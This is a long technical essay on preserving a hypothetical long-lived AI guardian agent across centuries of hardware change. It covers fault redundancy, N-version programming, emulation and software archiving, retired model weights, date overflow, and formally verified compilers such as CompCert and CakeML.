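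Ma and colleagues tried to detect real faults with little extra computation by adding checksums to the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's work, but the checksums did not catch errors reliably and raised false alarms. They concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best method available. Their healthy servers agreed exactly because they ran a compiler that fixed the order of operations, so any difference between two servers revealed a fault. Comparing results from different kinds of chip is harder, because correct machines may disagree in the last digits.

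### Redundant computers in flight

The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same program, and each sent its own commands to the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces. If one computer sent a wrong command, the hydraulic force from the other three overpowered it. Because the final vote took place in the actuators, it did not depend on a single electronic voter that could fail.

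The fifth computer ran a backup program that a different company had written, in case an error in the main software disabled the other four. The crews never had to use it in flight. But adding this safeguard introduced a fault that delayed the first launch in April 1981. The fifth computer failed to synchronise with the others because of a timing error that had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time they were switched on.

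A more recent case shows how a software update can weaken a redundant system. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising towards Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew received minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft, as ch-aviation reported in *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The vulnerability came from one computer running a recent software version, L104, and the remedy was to restore the previous version.

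Radiation flips bits in hardware, and new software could make an aircraft vulnerable to this if it lacks the usual protections. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that the other channels of a redundant system normally outvote the one with the flipped bit, and that programmers often add their own protection. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team stored every critical value three times, once with all its bits reversed. He suspects that the new software, L104, added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose data the program did not store in triplicate. He was guessing, and the official investigation was still open when he wrote.

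If Daniels is right, the redundancy was still there, but the new function did not use it. A guardian's keepers would run the same risk each time they ported its program. The new version could pass every ordinary test and still have lost some of its protection against hardware faults. The keepers would have to cause faults on purpose to find out, for example by flipping bits while the program runs.

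### Faults that every copy shares

If three units run the same faulty program on the same input, they produce the same wrong answer, and voting among them does not catch the error. A shared software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two navigation units ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so a number that had always stayed small enough on Ariane 4 grew too large for the space the program gave it, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

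N-version programming is meant to deal with shared design faults. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran every version on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

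Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes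 in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment.

Supporters of the method, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had followed no rigorous development process and had tested too little. In their own study, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six versions before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that coincident failures affect a voter whether or not the underlying faults are identical, and that the UCLA group had not reported testing for such failures. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 versions, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, in which failures were again not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults from the original experiment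 and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

The critics' argument about independence is weak, but voting did help. In the 1986 experiment, the average version failed on about 700 cases in a million and the average group of three on about 40, a seventeenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one.

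AI systems now make it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 tested whether this solves the problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 versions that passed the entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases in a million, against 115 expected. Many had made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

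Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the individual failures came from one bad version, which any two good ones could outvote. But when versions shared the same geometrical mistake, voting among them could not correct it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit when they tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that possible gain. Keepers who want different versions of the guardian's supporting software should therefore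 get them from different models or teams, but still expect the versions to share some mistakes.

### Voting among different agents

A further difficulty in applying this method to the guardian is that nobody has a complete specification of a learned agent. The launch program had a specification, so when two versions disagreed, at least one was wrong. The nearest thing to a specification of a learned agent is its own behaviour, and a second agent trained separately will behave differently.

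As a baseline for their hardware experiments, Ma and colleagues gave one model the same further training twice on a healthy server, changing only the order of the examples. The two resulting models were similarly accurate, but they gave different answers to 7 per cent of the questions in a reading task and 57 per cent in a mathematics task. The mathematics figure is high partly because both models got most of those questions wrong. Even so, separately trained guardians would probably disagree most on hard cases, where a wrong decision could be most serious.

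To counter random changes in values, Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds decide independently and taking the majority view. The random changes would tend to cancel out. But the majority may not behave like any of its members. Suppose a guardian should intervene in a laboratory if and only if the work there is dangerous and intervention would succeed. One agent believes both things, another believes only that the work is dangerous, and a third believes only that intervention would succeed. Two out of three agree with each condition, yet two out of three vote against intervening, so the majority's views are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent.

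The keepers can avoid this by varying only the hardware and software that run the agent. They could run identical weights on different makes of chip, with inference programs written by separate teams, and compare the outputs. This would expose many faults in the chips and the software, but not a flaw in the weights, which every copy would share. Protecting against such a flaw requires agents with different weights, which the makers would have to include from the start. The guardian would then be the whole committee, and its keepers would have to preserve every member and the rule for counting their votes.

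## What software preservation has taught about old programs

Error correction and voting protect a program only while some machine can still run it. Librarians and archivists have worked since the 1990s on what to do when no such machine is left. They mostly deal with documents, but documents also depend on software and hardware. Even a PDF needs a reader program, an operating system to run the reader and a computer to run the operating system, as Nautilus' *Will You Be Able to Read This Article in 1000 Years* explains.

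### Conversion and emulation

Archivists have two main ways to keep an old file usable. One is to convert it to a current format before the old one becomes unreadable, and to convert it again when that format goes out of use. Archivists call this migration, but for an agent the word can mean any move to a new machine. For a program, the equivalent of converting a file is porting. The other way is to leave the file and its original software unchanged and open the file in that software on an emulator.

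*Avoiding Technological Quicksand* (Rothenberg, 1999) makes the best-known case for emulation. It compares repeated conversion to translating Homer into modern English by way of every language spoken in between. Each conversion is likely to lose something, and each poses new problems, so experience with the last one helps little. Conversion also can't be postponed, because the software that reads the old format may disappear.

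Rothenberg argued for imitating the hardware instead of the program because nobody has a full description of what most programs do, and he thought the only way to find out was to run them. Processors are fully described because engineers need the description to build them. One emulator written from that description can run every program made for the processor, and its writers can test it on programs whose results they know. Rothenberg therefore wanted archives to store each document with its original software, a specification for the emulator and instructions in plain text. His argument applies even more strongly to a learned agent than to a word processor, since nobody can write down what the agent should do in every case.

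Archivists objected that emulation preserves the wrong thing. Bearman (1999), in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records*, gave the example of an employer's personnel system. If someone saved the whole system today and emulated it in fifty years, it could produce new payslips that looked like old ones, but it would have no record of the payslips the employer actually issued. Bearman argued that an archive should instead save the system's inputs and outputs at the time. He also doubted that companies would hand over the secret specifications an emulator needs. AI chips present the same difficulty, because their makers leave parts of the arithmetic undocumented.

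Bearman made an exception for records that are themselves executable code, and a guardian's program is such a record. His objection still applies to the guardian's history, so the keepers should keep a running record of the reports it receives and the orders it gives, rather than rely on reconstructing them later from a working copy of the program.

According to Rosenthal (2015), most archives chose conversion. Emulation has since become common enough that CLIR's 2025 guide, *An Overview of Emulation as a Preservation Method*, describes how archives use it. Conversion works reasonably well for documents because a reader can usually see whether the text survived, but a guardian's keepers can't tell whether a ported agent is right just by looking at it.

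### A computer simple enough to rebuild

Rothenberg's plan leaves the hardest work to people who have never seen the old machine. Lorie (2000), in *Long-Term Archiving of Digital Information*, asked how they would know their emulator was correct if no original existed to compare it with. He proposed writing the emulator now, but for an imaginary machine called the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC).

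Suppose an archive wants to preserve a program from 2000 until 2100. In 2000, its staff store the program's machine code, a description of the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC), and a second program, written in UVC instructions, that imitates the processor the first one runs on. They can test the imitation right away against the real processor. In 2100, somebody reads the description and writes a small program, called an interpreter, that carries out UVC instructions on a computer of that time. The interpreter runs the imitation of the old processor, which runs the old program.

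The UVC has to be easy to describe, but its design can ignore physical limits because nobody will ever build it. Lorie and van Diessen (2005), in *UVC*, describe a version that IBM developed in a joint study with the National Library of the Netherlands. It has an unlimited number of registers (the slots in which a processor holds the numbers it is working on), each of unlimited length, and its memory is a row of bits. Van Diessen (2009) says it has 25 instructions. For equipment such as printers, Lorie proposed imaginary devices. The old program sends a page to an imaginary printer as a grid of black and white dots, and people in 2100 would have to write only a short program that passes the grid to whatever they print with.

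Later designers thought the UVC too complicated. In *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, Nguyen and Kay (2015) proposed a much smaller machine, Chifir. In *Bootstrapping instruction set* (Sitaker, 2018), a programmer reports writing a working Chifir, including the screen, in an hour and 111 lines of code. The Eternal Software Initiative aims for a machine description that fits on a napkin, with programs etched on titanium as long lists of numbers. Its machine, which is among the entries in the IOCCC programming contest, has one basic instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. Binun, Dolev and Li had earlier suggested, in *Archiving Programs for the Future*, archiving programs in this form with an error-correcting code.

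One instruction is enough for any calculation, but it makes programs longer. To add *a* to *b*, the machine subtracts *a* from a cell holding 0, which leaves −*a* in that cell. It then subtracts the cell from *b*, and subtracts the cell from itself to reset it to 0. The project has nevertheless run Linux, a full modern operating system, on a slightly extended version of the machine, according to Linuxiac's *Someone Wants Linux to Still Boot 1,000 Years From Now*.

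Rosenthal argued on his blog, DSHR (2016), that such schemes fail mainly for financial reasons, which a simpler machine does not address. Archives must pay the whole cost at the start for a benefit that comes centuries later, so they can afford to treat very few items this way. He also thought it unlikely that anyone today could list the problems of the next thousand years, let alone solve them all at once. He preferred to get material safely through the next few decades and then plan again with better technology.

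The point about money matters less for a guardian, because its makers would consider this single item worth almost any expense, but the point about unknown problems does apply. Lorie and van Diessen conceded in a footnote that the UVC itself might change, so they gave every archived document a version number. Gladney (2004), who developed Lorie's scheme further, wrote that the hardest cases were programs that depend on real time and on input and output in the physical world, such as those for robots, and left them to future work. A guardian with sensors and machinery would be one of these cases.

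### Emulators on top of emulators

When a machine running an emulator goes out of use, the easiest way to keep the old program running is to emulate that machine too. The program's maintainers never have to understand the oldest layer again, because they only need to imitate the machine that is about to disappear. They can also test the new emulator against a working example of that machine.

Emulation slows programs down. *Designing an archival virtual machine* estimates that a simple emulator needs about five to nine instructions of the real machine to fetch, interpret and carry out each old instruction. If that emulator runs on a second emulator, each of those instructions in turn takes five to nine, so the slowdowns multiply. The alternative is to discard the old emulator at each change and write a new one from the original description. The table assumes a sevenfold slowdown per layer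 and a 1 per cent chance that each emulator contains an unnoticed fault.

| Machine changes so far | Slowdown, stacked | Chance that a running layer is faulty, stacked | Slowdown, rewritten | Chance that the running emulator is faulty, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times | 1% | 7 times | 1% |
| 2 | 49 times | 2% | 7 times | 1% |
| 10 | about 280 million times | 10% | 7 times | 1% |
| 100 | about 10⁸⁴ times | 63% | 7 times | 1% |

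Faster hardware has so far more than made up for the slowdown from a layer or two of emulation. In 2020 the computer scientist Dan Ingalls wrote a new interpreter for Smalltalk-72, a programming language from the early 1970s, and he reports in *Welcome to the Smalltalk Zoo* that it runs over 500 times as fast as the original. But no improvement in hardware could make up for a hundred layers. Better emulators greatly reduce the slowdown by translating whole stretches of old code once and reusing the result. Even if each layer added only 20 per cent to the running time, though, a hundred layers would make the agent about 83 million times slower.

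Rewriting avoids this and keeps faults from accumulating. Across a hundred rewrites there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one emulator was faulty, but replacing that emulator removes the fault, unless the agent has meanwhile written something false into its memory. The weak point is the original description. If it leaves a detail unspecified, each new writer has to guess, because the original machine no longer exists to check against.

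Lorie's scheme is a compromise with two layers, the interpreter and the imitation of the old processor, so the slowdown stays at about 49 times. He suggested checking each new interpreter by running the same programs on it and its predecessor. Any error this check misses becomes part of the standard for the next interpreter. The keepers should also store test programs with the original machine's results, and check every later emulator against them.

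Lorie was not worried about speed, since the computers of 2100 would be much faster and someone opening an old document can wait, but a guardian often couldn't. A network that uses a trillion weights to produce each fragment of text does about two trillion additions and multiplications per fragment. The UVC calculates only with whole numbers, so each addition or multiplication might take 50 UVC instructions, and each of those might take seven instructions on the real machine. A processor core that carries out ten billion instructions a second would then need about 19 hours per fragment. Adding processors wouldn't help much, because the UVC does one thing at a time. For an AI agent, a machine like this would be more useful as a slow reference for checking a fast port than as the machine the agent runs on.

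### Programs that people have brought back

In 2021 Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Hardly anyone had seen the original program for at least 50 years. A programmer elsewhere had written his own version in the language Lisp, working from Weizenbaum's description. That version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and unintentionally displaced the original, so researchers came to believe that ELIZA had always been a Lisp program.

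Lane, Hay and colleagues got the original ELIZA running on 21 December 2024, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). They used an emulator of its computer, the IBM 7094, and a restored copy of its operating system. They typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines of the program and its supporting code by hand because scanning software read the old print badly. The code had few comments, and several functions were missing. They found no documentation for one, called LETTER, so they inferred from the code around it that it sorted characters into 14 classes, and wrote a replacement. The program still crashed after the first remark until they corrected a single character. In the version that ran, 96 per cent of the code was exactly as they had found it.

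The revived ELIZA reproduced the conversation that Weizenbaum published in 1966 after small corrections to the script and a change to one input. The result differed in only two places, where the printout lacked a feature of the published version. The program also crashes when given a number, as in "you are 999 today". The team left this bug in because they wanted the program as it was. People who promise to keep an AI agent unchanged would have to decide beforehand whether a bug like this counts as part of the agent.

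The BBC Domesday Project of 1986 became hard to use within 16 years. About a million people contributed to this portrait of Britain, made for the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book. The BBC published it on two video discs that needed a special player and a particular computer. By 2002 few working players were left. The universities of Leeds and Michigan demonstrated an emulator that year, and other specialists recovered better pictures from the original master videotapes. In 2011 the BBC put the contents of one disc on the web, without the original navigation, and closed the site in 2018.

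A second record had also saved the data from the 1960 US census. Rothenberg relates in *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* that some of the census's digital tapes became unreadable, but the raw returns were on microfilm, so apparently nothing irreplaceable was lost. Nobody had made either second record to guard against obsolete computers.

Voyager 1, a space probe that NASA launched in 1977, shows that engineers can repair an old program on hardware they can't replace. In November 2023 the probe began to send a meaningless repeating pattern. The following March, engineers obtained a full copy of the memory in the computer that packages the probe's data, compared it with an earlier copy, and found that a failed chip had damaged about 3 per cent of it. No free stretch of memory was large enough for the lost code, so they divided the code into pieces, put these in different places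 and corrected every reference between them. They sent the first piece on 18 April 2024 and had readable data about the spacecraft's condition two days later. All four working science instruments were sending data again by June. The program in Voyager's memory is no longer identical to the old one bit for bit, but it does the same job. The repair was possible because people could still work out what each part of the old code did.

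Ordinary scientific software usually gets less care. In 2019 the journal *ReScience C* challenged researchers to rerun their own code from papers at least ten years old. Thirty-five entrants proposed 43 papers and produced 28 reports. They probably succeeded more often than others would, since they had written the code and chose which papers to try. Typical obstacles were lost source code and changes to libraries and programming languages. For example, Python 3 cannot run many programs written for Python 2.

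### Keeping the weights of retired models

AI companies have only begun to think about this. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its public models and of models it uses heavily inside the company. For each retired model, it also produces a report and interviews the model. On its customer page *Model deprecations*, the company says it hopes to make past models public again at some point and acknowledges that researchers lose access to them in the meantime. In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

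Weights can't run without software, just as the ELIZA script can't run without its program. The tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments and gives each a number, is easily forgotten. If its list of numbers were lost, the network would receive and return nonsense even if the weights were intact. The keepers would also need the template that arranges instructions and conversation into one text, and the exact versions of the libraries that the inference program calls.

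A reader of Mowshowitz's article suggested that companies restart old models from time to time. The reader thought this would take little computing, but would be harder if the software the models depend on was difficult to install. The suggestion was for the models' sake, but restarts would also be a good way for keepers to test whether their archives still work. An archived model that nobody has restarted for ten years may be missing something it needs to run, and the people who could supply it may have left.

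### Clocks and dates

Some of the things a program depends on, such as the current date, are not files. Many programs store the time as a signed 64-bit count of nanoseconds since the start of 1970. The largest possible count is 2⁶³ − 1, or about 9.22 × 10¹⁸ nanoseconds, which is a little over 292 years, so the count runs out on 11 April 2262. On the next tick it typically jumps to the most negative value, which the program reads as a date in September 1677. An agent started in 2026 would reach this point after 236 years even if none of its bits had changed.

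Emulation doesn't help, because an accurate emulator reproduces the overflow. In the late 1990s the Long Now Foundation warned that most computers' clocks would not let them work past 1999, and organisations avoided most of the trouble by changing their programs. The keepers of a frozen program could instead give it a false date, but this can cause confusion. In a session that Lane and colleagues printed, ELIZA's revived operating system shows a login on 8 January of the year 14 and the last logout on 24 December of the same year. The year apparently doesn't advance, so the earlier session seems to have ended eleven months after the new one began. That is harmless for a chatbot from the 1960s, but an agent that sorts its records by date could mistake an old warning for a new one.

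A date can also affect a learned agent directly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes ReproFuse, a system designed to make language models give the same answers on different chips. One of the three test models, Llama 3.2, has a template that inserts the current date into its standing instructions; the other two have no date in their templates. When a series of tests ran past midnight, Llama 3.2 received slightly different instructions. For up to 37.6 per cent of prompts, its outputs differed between chips when they would otherwise have matched. This looked just like a hardware effect, but the team removed it by keeping the date constant.

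Keepers should use a fixed date in every test of a guardian, because it would make comparisons between machines cleaner. The choice is harder in service. A fixed date would give the agent a false belief about the present, but if it were given the true date, it would eventually read a year such as 4026. That year hardly appears in its training data as the present, and nobody could be sure in advance how the agent's behaviour would change.

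### Software that has to change

These are examples of a pattern that the computer scientist Meir Lehman described in the 1970s, after studying the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system across releases. His first law is that a program used in the real world becomes less and less satisfactory unless people continually adapt it. His second is that the program grows more complex as they adapt it, unless they work to prevent this.

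Lehman reasoned that every program contains countless assumptions about its surroundings, most of which nobody wrote down. Some become false as the surroundings change, and the program itself contributes to that change because people alter their habits once they have it. A guardian would be an extreme case, because some people would try to avoid it. If it watched laboratories for a certain kind of equipment, they would design different equipment.

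He exempted programs whose correctness depends only on a specification. A program that finds square roots does not go out of date, because square roots stay the same. Running a given set of weights on a given input is also a definite calculation, once the arithmetic and any random choices are fixed. To keep a guardian fixed, the keepers could freeze that calculation and surround it with an interface layer that presents a changing world to the agent in a form that never changes. Lorie's imaginary printer is a simple example of such a layer.

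Such a layer would handle many changes. If new cameras have ten times the resolution, it can shrink their pictures to the size the agent expects. It can translate new file formats and network protocols into old ones, and divide time into eras short enough for the old clock to count. In each of these cases, people can specify the correct translation exactly and test for it.

The layer works much less well for things that had no counterpart in the makers' time. Suppose that in 2400 the first sign of a dangerous technology is a kind of measurement nobody made in 2026. The layer could describe it to the agent in words, but whoever chose the words would partly decide what the agent concluded. The layer also works in the real world, so Lehman's laws apply to it. The keepers would have to keep changing it, and it would probably become more complicated over the centuries. Their changes could alter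 what the agent does without changing its weights, so the layer needs as much protection from error and tampering as the agent itself.

Plain text is probably the best form for the fixed side of the interface, because language can describe things that do not exist yet. But language also changes, and after enough centuries the layer would have to translate everything the guardian reads and writes. Few English speakers can read the English of a thousand years ago without study.

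## Compiling for a new machine with proof

Emulation would often be too slow for a guardian, so its keepers would sometimes have to port it, and a port depends on a compiler. Ordinary compilers make mistakes. The manual of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, cites a 1995 report of faulty integer division in twelve of twenty commercial compilers. CompCert's developers responded by proving mathematically that their compiler translates correctly. On paper, the proof would fill hundreds of pages that no mathematician would want to check, so they wrote it in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant. This kind of software helps people write a formal proof and checks every step.

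### What the theorem guarantees

Computer scientists call the property that CompCert's developers proved semantic preservation. In outline:

> For every source program S, if the compiler turns S into code C without reporting an error, and S never does anything undefined, then every observable behaviour of C is one that S allows.

A program's observable behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, whether it stops, and whether it stops normally or with an error. It doesn't include running time or memory use, so a guardian's compiled program could satisfy the theorem and still answer too late to be useful.

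The condition about undefined behaviour matters because the C language does not define the result of certain mistakes, such as reading past the end of an array. Suppose the guardian's program makes this mistake, and the old compiler happened to leave a zero in the place it reads. The agent could have worked normally for centuries. A verified compiler might put something else there, which would change the agent even though the theorem still held. The keepers therefore need separate evidence that the source code has no undefined behaviour, and existing tools can prove this for some programs.

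A source program can also allow more than one behaviour. C does not specify whether f or g runs first in f() + g(), so if both write to a log, two correct compilers can produce different logs. The theorem relates the new machine code to the source, not to the old machine code, so keepers who want identical behaviour need a source program that allows only one behaviour for each input.

### One program through one pass

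CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, and its developers proved semantic preservation separately for each one. The overall theorem follows by chaining the 15 proofs together. A small example shows what such a proof has to establish:

1. Read a number *n* from a sensor.
2. Set *limit* to 6 × 10.
3. If *n* is greater than *limit*, output 1. Otherwise output 0.

An optimising pass can work out 6 × 10 in advance, write 60 into step 3 and drop step 2. If the sensor reads 75, the two programs run like this:

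| Original program | Its memory afterwards | Optimised program | Its memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads *n* | *n* = 75 | reads *n* | *n* = 75 |
| sets *limit* | *n* = 75, *limit* = 60 | does nothing | *n* = 75 |
| compares *n* with *limit*, outputs 1 | *n* = 75, *limit* = 60 | compares *n* with 60, outputs 1 | *n* = 75 |

The proof, called a simulation proof, relates the states of the two programs. A state is the place a program has reached together with the contents of its memory. Two states match if the programs have reached corresponding places, *n* has the same value in both and, once the original has passed step 2, *limit* is 60. The proof shows that the programs start in matching states, and that whenever the original takes a step, the optimised program can take zero or more steps to reach a matching state again, with the same inputs and outputs along the way. The two programs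 therefore match throughout, whatever the sensor reads.

Allowing zero steps means the original could run forever while the optimised program does nothing. To rule this out, the proof gives each state a whole number, which goes down every time the optimised program takes no step. Since the number can't fall below zero, the optimised program must eventually take a step.

This argument shows that the compiled code can match whatever the source does, while the theorem requires that the source can match whatever the compiled code does. Yallop (2025) explains in *Verified compilation* that the first implies the second if the compiled code is deterministic, because it can then do only one thing for given inputs, and the simulation has already matched that to the source.

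The real proof has to cover every program the pass might receive, so it goes through the kinds of instruction one by one. In the version described in Xavier Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), some passes need only a lock-step simulation, in which each step of the original program corresponds to exactly one step of the transformed program.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

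The alternative to proving a compiler correct once is translation validation. The compiler stays unproved, but a second program, the validator, compares the output of each compilation with the input and rejects it if it can't confirm that they agree. The validator can have its own correctness proof, which is often much easier to write than a proof of the compiler. CompCert uses this method for register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few registers. According to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, validating a finished allocation is much easier than proving the correctness of the program that finds it.

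A newer compiler, Axon, relies on validation for nearly all its optimisations. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how the AI coding agent Claude Code, under Rinard's supervision, wrote the whole compiler and its proofs in 34 days. Axon compiles a small language modelled on Fortran. Its basic translation steps have proofs, but its optimisations only produce certificates, lists of claims such as "*limit* is 60 at this point". A checker with a correctness proof examines each certificate. If the checker rejects one, the compiler discards that optimisation and continues with the slower program.

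This arrangement caught a mistake in an early optimisation, which assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop has that value throughout the loop. That is false if the loop later sets the variable to something else, and the checker rejected the certificate for such a loop. In loops that set the variable only once, the optimisation was harmless and the compiler could keep using it. The arrangement made compilation slower. The slowest of 24 benchmark programs took 103 seconds to compile with optimisation and about one second without.

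A guardian's keepers would compile one program once for each new kind of machine, so they could spend months checking the result. They need proof that this one program was compiled correctly, not a compiler that is right about every program. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, already work this way for some processors. They compile the kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and then use separate tools to prove that the machine code keeps the meaning of the source.

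The keepers could also rewrite parts of the program and prove the new version equivalent to the old. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to make 189 short programs faster and to prove that each new version returns the same result as the original for every input. The agents succeeded with 156. The old program serves as the specification, which would suit a guardian because nobody could write a better one. But the method does not yet cover input and output operations or calls to outside code. To try it on larger software, Ye and colleagues first had to translate programs from C and other languages into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. They checked those translations against the originals only by testing.

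Tests alone can miss many errors. Ye and colleagues cite an audit of programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The audit found correctness failures in 39.5 per cent of the programs that one automatic optimisation system had accepted.

### Random tests and everyday use

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the best-known comparison of ordinary and verified compilers. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it for two and a half years to look for compiler bugs. They reported more than 325. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They also found some errors in the unproved parts of CompCert, a verified compiler, but after its developers fixed these, the researchers tested the version then under development for six years of processor time and found no case where it produced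 wrong code.

The bug counts are out of date, since developers have fixed those bugs and added new features that have bugs of their own. The locations of the bugs are more informative. *Verified compilation of a purely functional language to a realistic machine semantics* (Kanabar, 2023) reports that the bugs found in verified compilers were all in parts that the proofs assume are correct.

CompCert is also used to compile control software for nuclear plants, as *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes. The engineers there avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof. CompCert's code runs about 10 per cent slower than GCC's at the first level of optimisation. The gap is wider for programs with many matrix calculations, such as those that run neural networks, because CompCert lacks aggressive loop optimisations.

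### A compiler that compiles itself

The verified compiler also has to be compiled, in two steps that have no proof. Rocq converts most of CompCert into the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then turns that into machine code.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language similar to Standard ML, avoids this gap by compiling itself. Its developers wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in the proof assistant HOL4 and used HOL4 to derive an equivalent program in the CakeML language. They then ran the function on that program inside HOL4, which produced a theorem that the compiler, given its own source, outputs a particular string of machine code. Since the compiler is correct for every source program, including its own, that machine code is a correct compiler. This process uses no outside compiler, which also removes one opportunity for deliberate tampering.

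The theorem still depends on a description of the processor. For the Armv8 family of chips, CakeML at first used a description that nobody had validated against Arm's official specification. Kanabar replaced it with one derived from that specification. In 2019, researchers proved the circuit design of a much simpler processor, Silver, correct and joined that proof to CakeML's, so that one theorem covers everything from the source program to the circuit design. It does not cover the tools that turn the design into hardware, or the hardware itself. A worn chip that miscalculates violates the theorem's assumptions, so the keepers would need redundant machines even with a verified processor.

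### What the proofs take on trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof assumes is correct without checking. *QED at Large* (2020) divides it into formal descriptions of parts of the system, parts that have no formal description, and the tools that check the proofs. Recent work includes an example of a problem with each.

A formal description can be wrong. Many chips have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds or subtracts a third, rounding only at the end. In Axon's description, the instruction also rounds after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 then gives 0 according to the description, but 0.0001 on the chip. Axon's description of the source language makes the same simplification, so the proof still succeeds. Neural networks use this instruction constantly, and a proof based on such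 a description would not guarantee a guardian's exact outputs.

The operating system caused a different kind of problem. Apple's macOS reserves the x18 register on its ARM processors for its own use, but Axon's register allocator stored ordinary values there, where the operating system could overwrite them. The machine description covered the hardware but not the operating system, so a proof could easily have missed this. Rinard found the fault because a test program gave a different answer from a reference version, and he then had the compiler check for reserved registers. He writes that he scanned the unproved parts of Axon but did not audit them rigorously.

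Assembling and linking also usually lack a proof. CompCert's theorem ends at assembly code, a symbolic form of the processor's instructions. An assembler turns this into machine code, and a linker joins separately compiled pieces into one program. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), CompCert must also be trusted, without proof, to pass data between functions in the way that code from other compilers expects. It does not always do so, because CompCert and GCC put certain grouped data in different places. In some tests, a function compiled by GCC read its input from places where its CompCert-compiled caller had written nothing, although each worked correctly with code from its own compiler.

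The proof checker can be faulty too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) cites an average of one critical bug a year in the proof checker Coq. One of these bugs let users prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless think it very unlikely that such a bug has let a compiler error through by accident. Somebody would have to trigger the bug unknowingly, in a way that looked innocent to readers of the code and produced an error too rare for tests to find. This argument is convincing for proofs that people write, but somewhat less so for proofs by AI agents that try thousands of variants until the checker accepts one.

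### Replacing the chip and the proof system

The keepers would have to repeat this work for each new family of chips, which needs its own formal description and new proofs for the last passes of the compiler. CompCert has five descriptions, for PowerPC, x86, RISC-V and two versions of ARM. This limited range has already put off some users. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) concerns Copilot, a system that generates monitoring programs in C. Copilot's developers experimented with CompCert when it didn't support many of their users' chips, and they still rely on an ordinary compiler.

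Proof assistants are software too, so they will also go out of use. In 2026, a team moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, the best available example of replacing a proof system. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing many AI agents finished the main work in about six weeks. The parts they moved take up about 149,000 lines in Rocq and about 392,000 in Lean.

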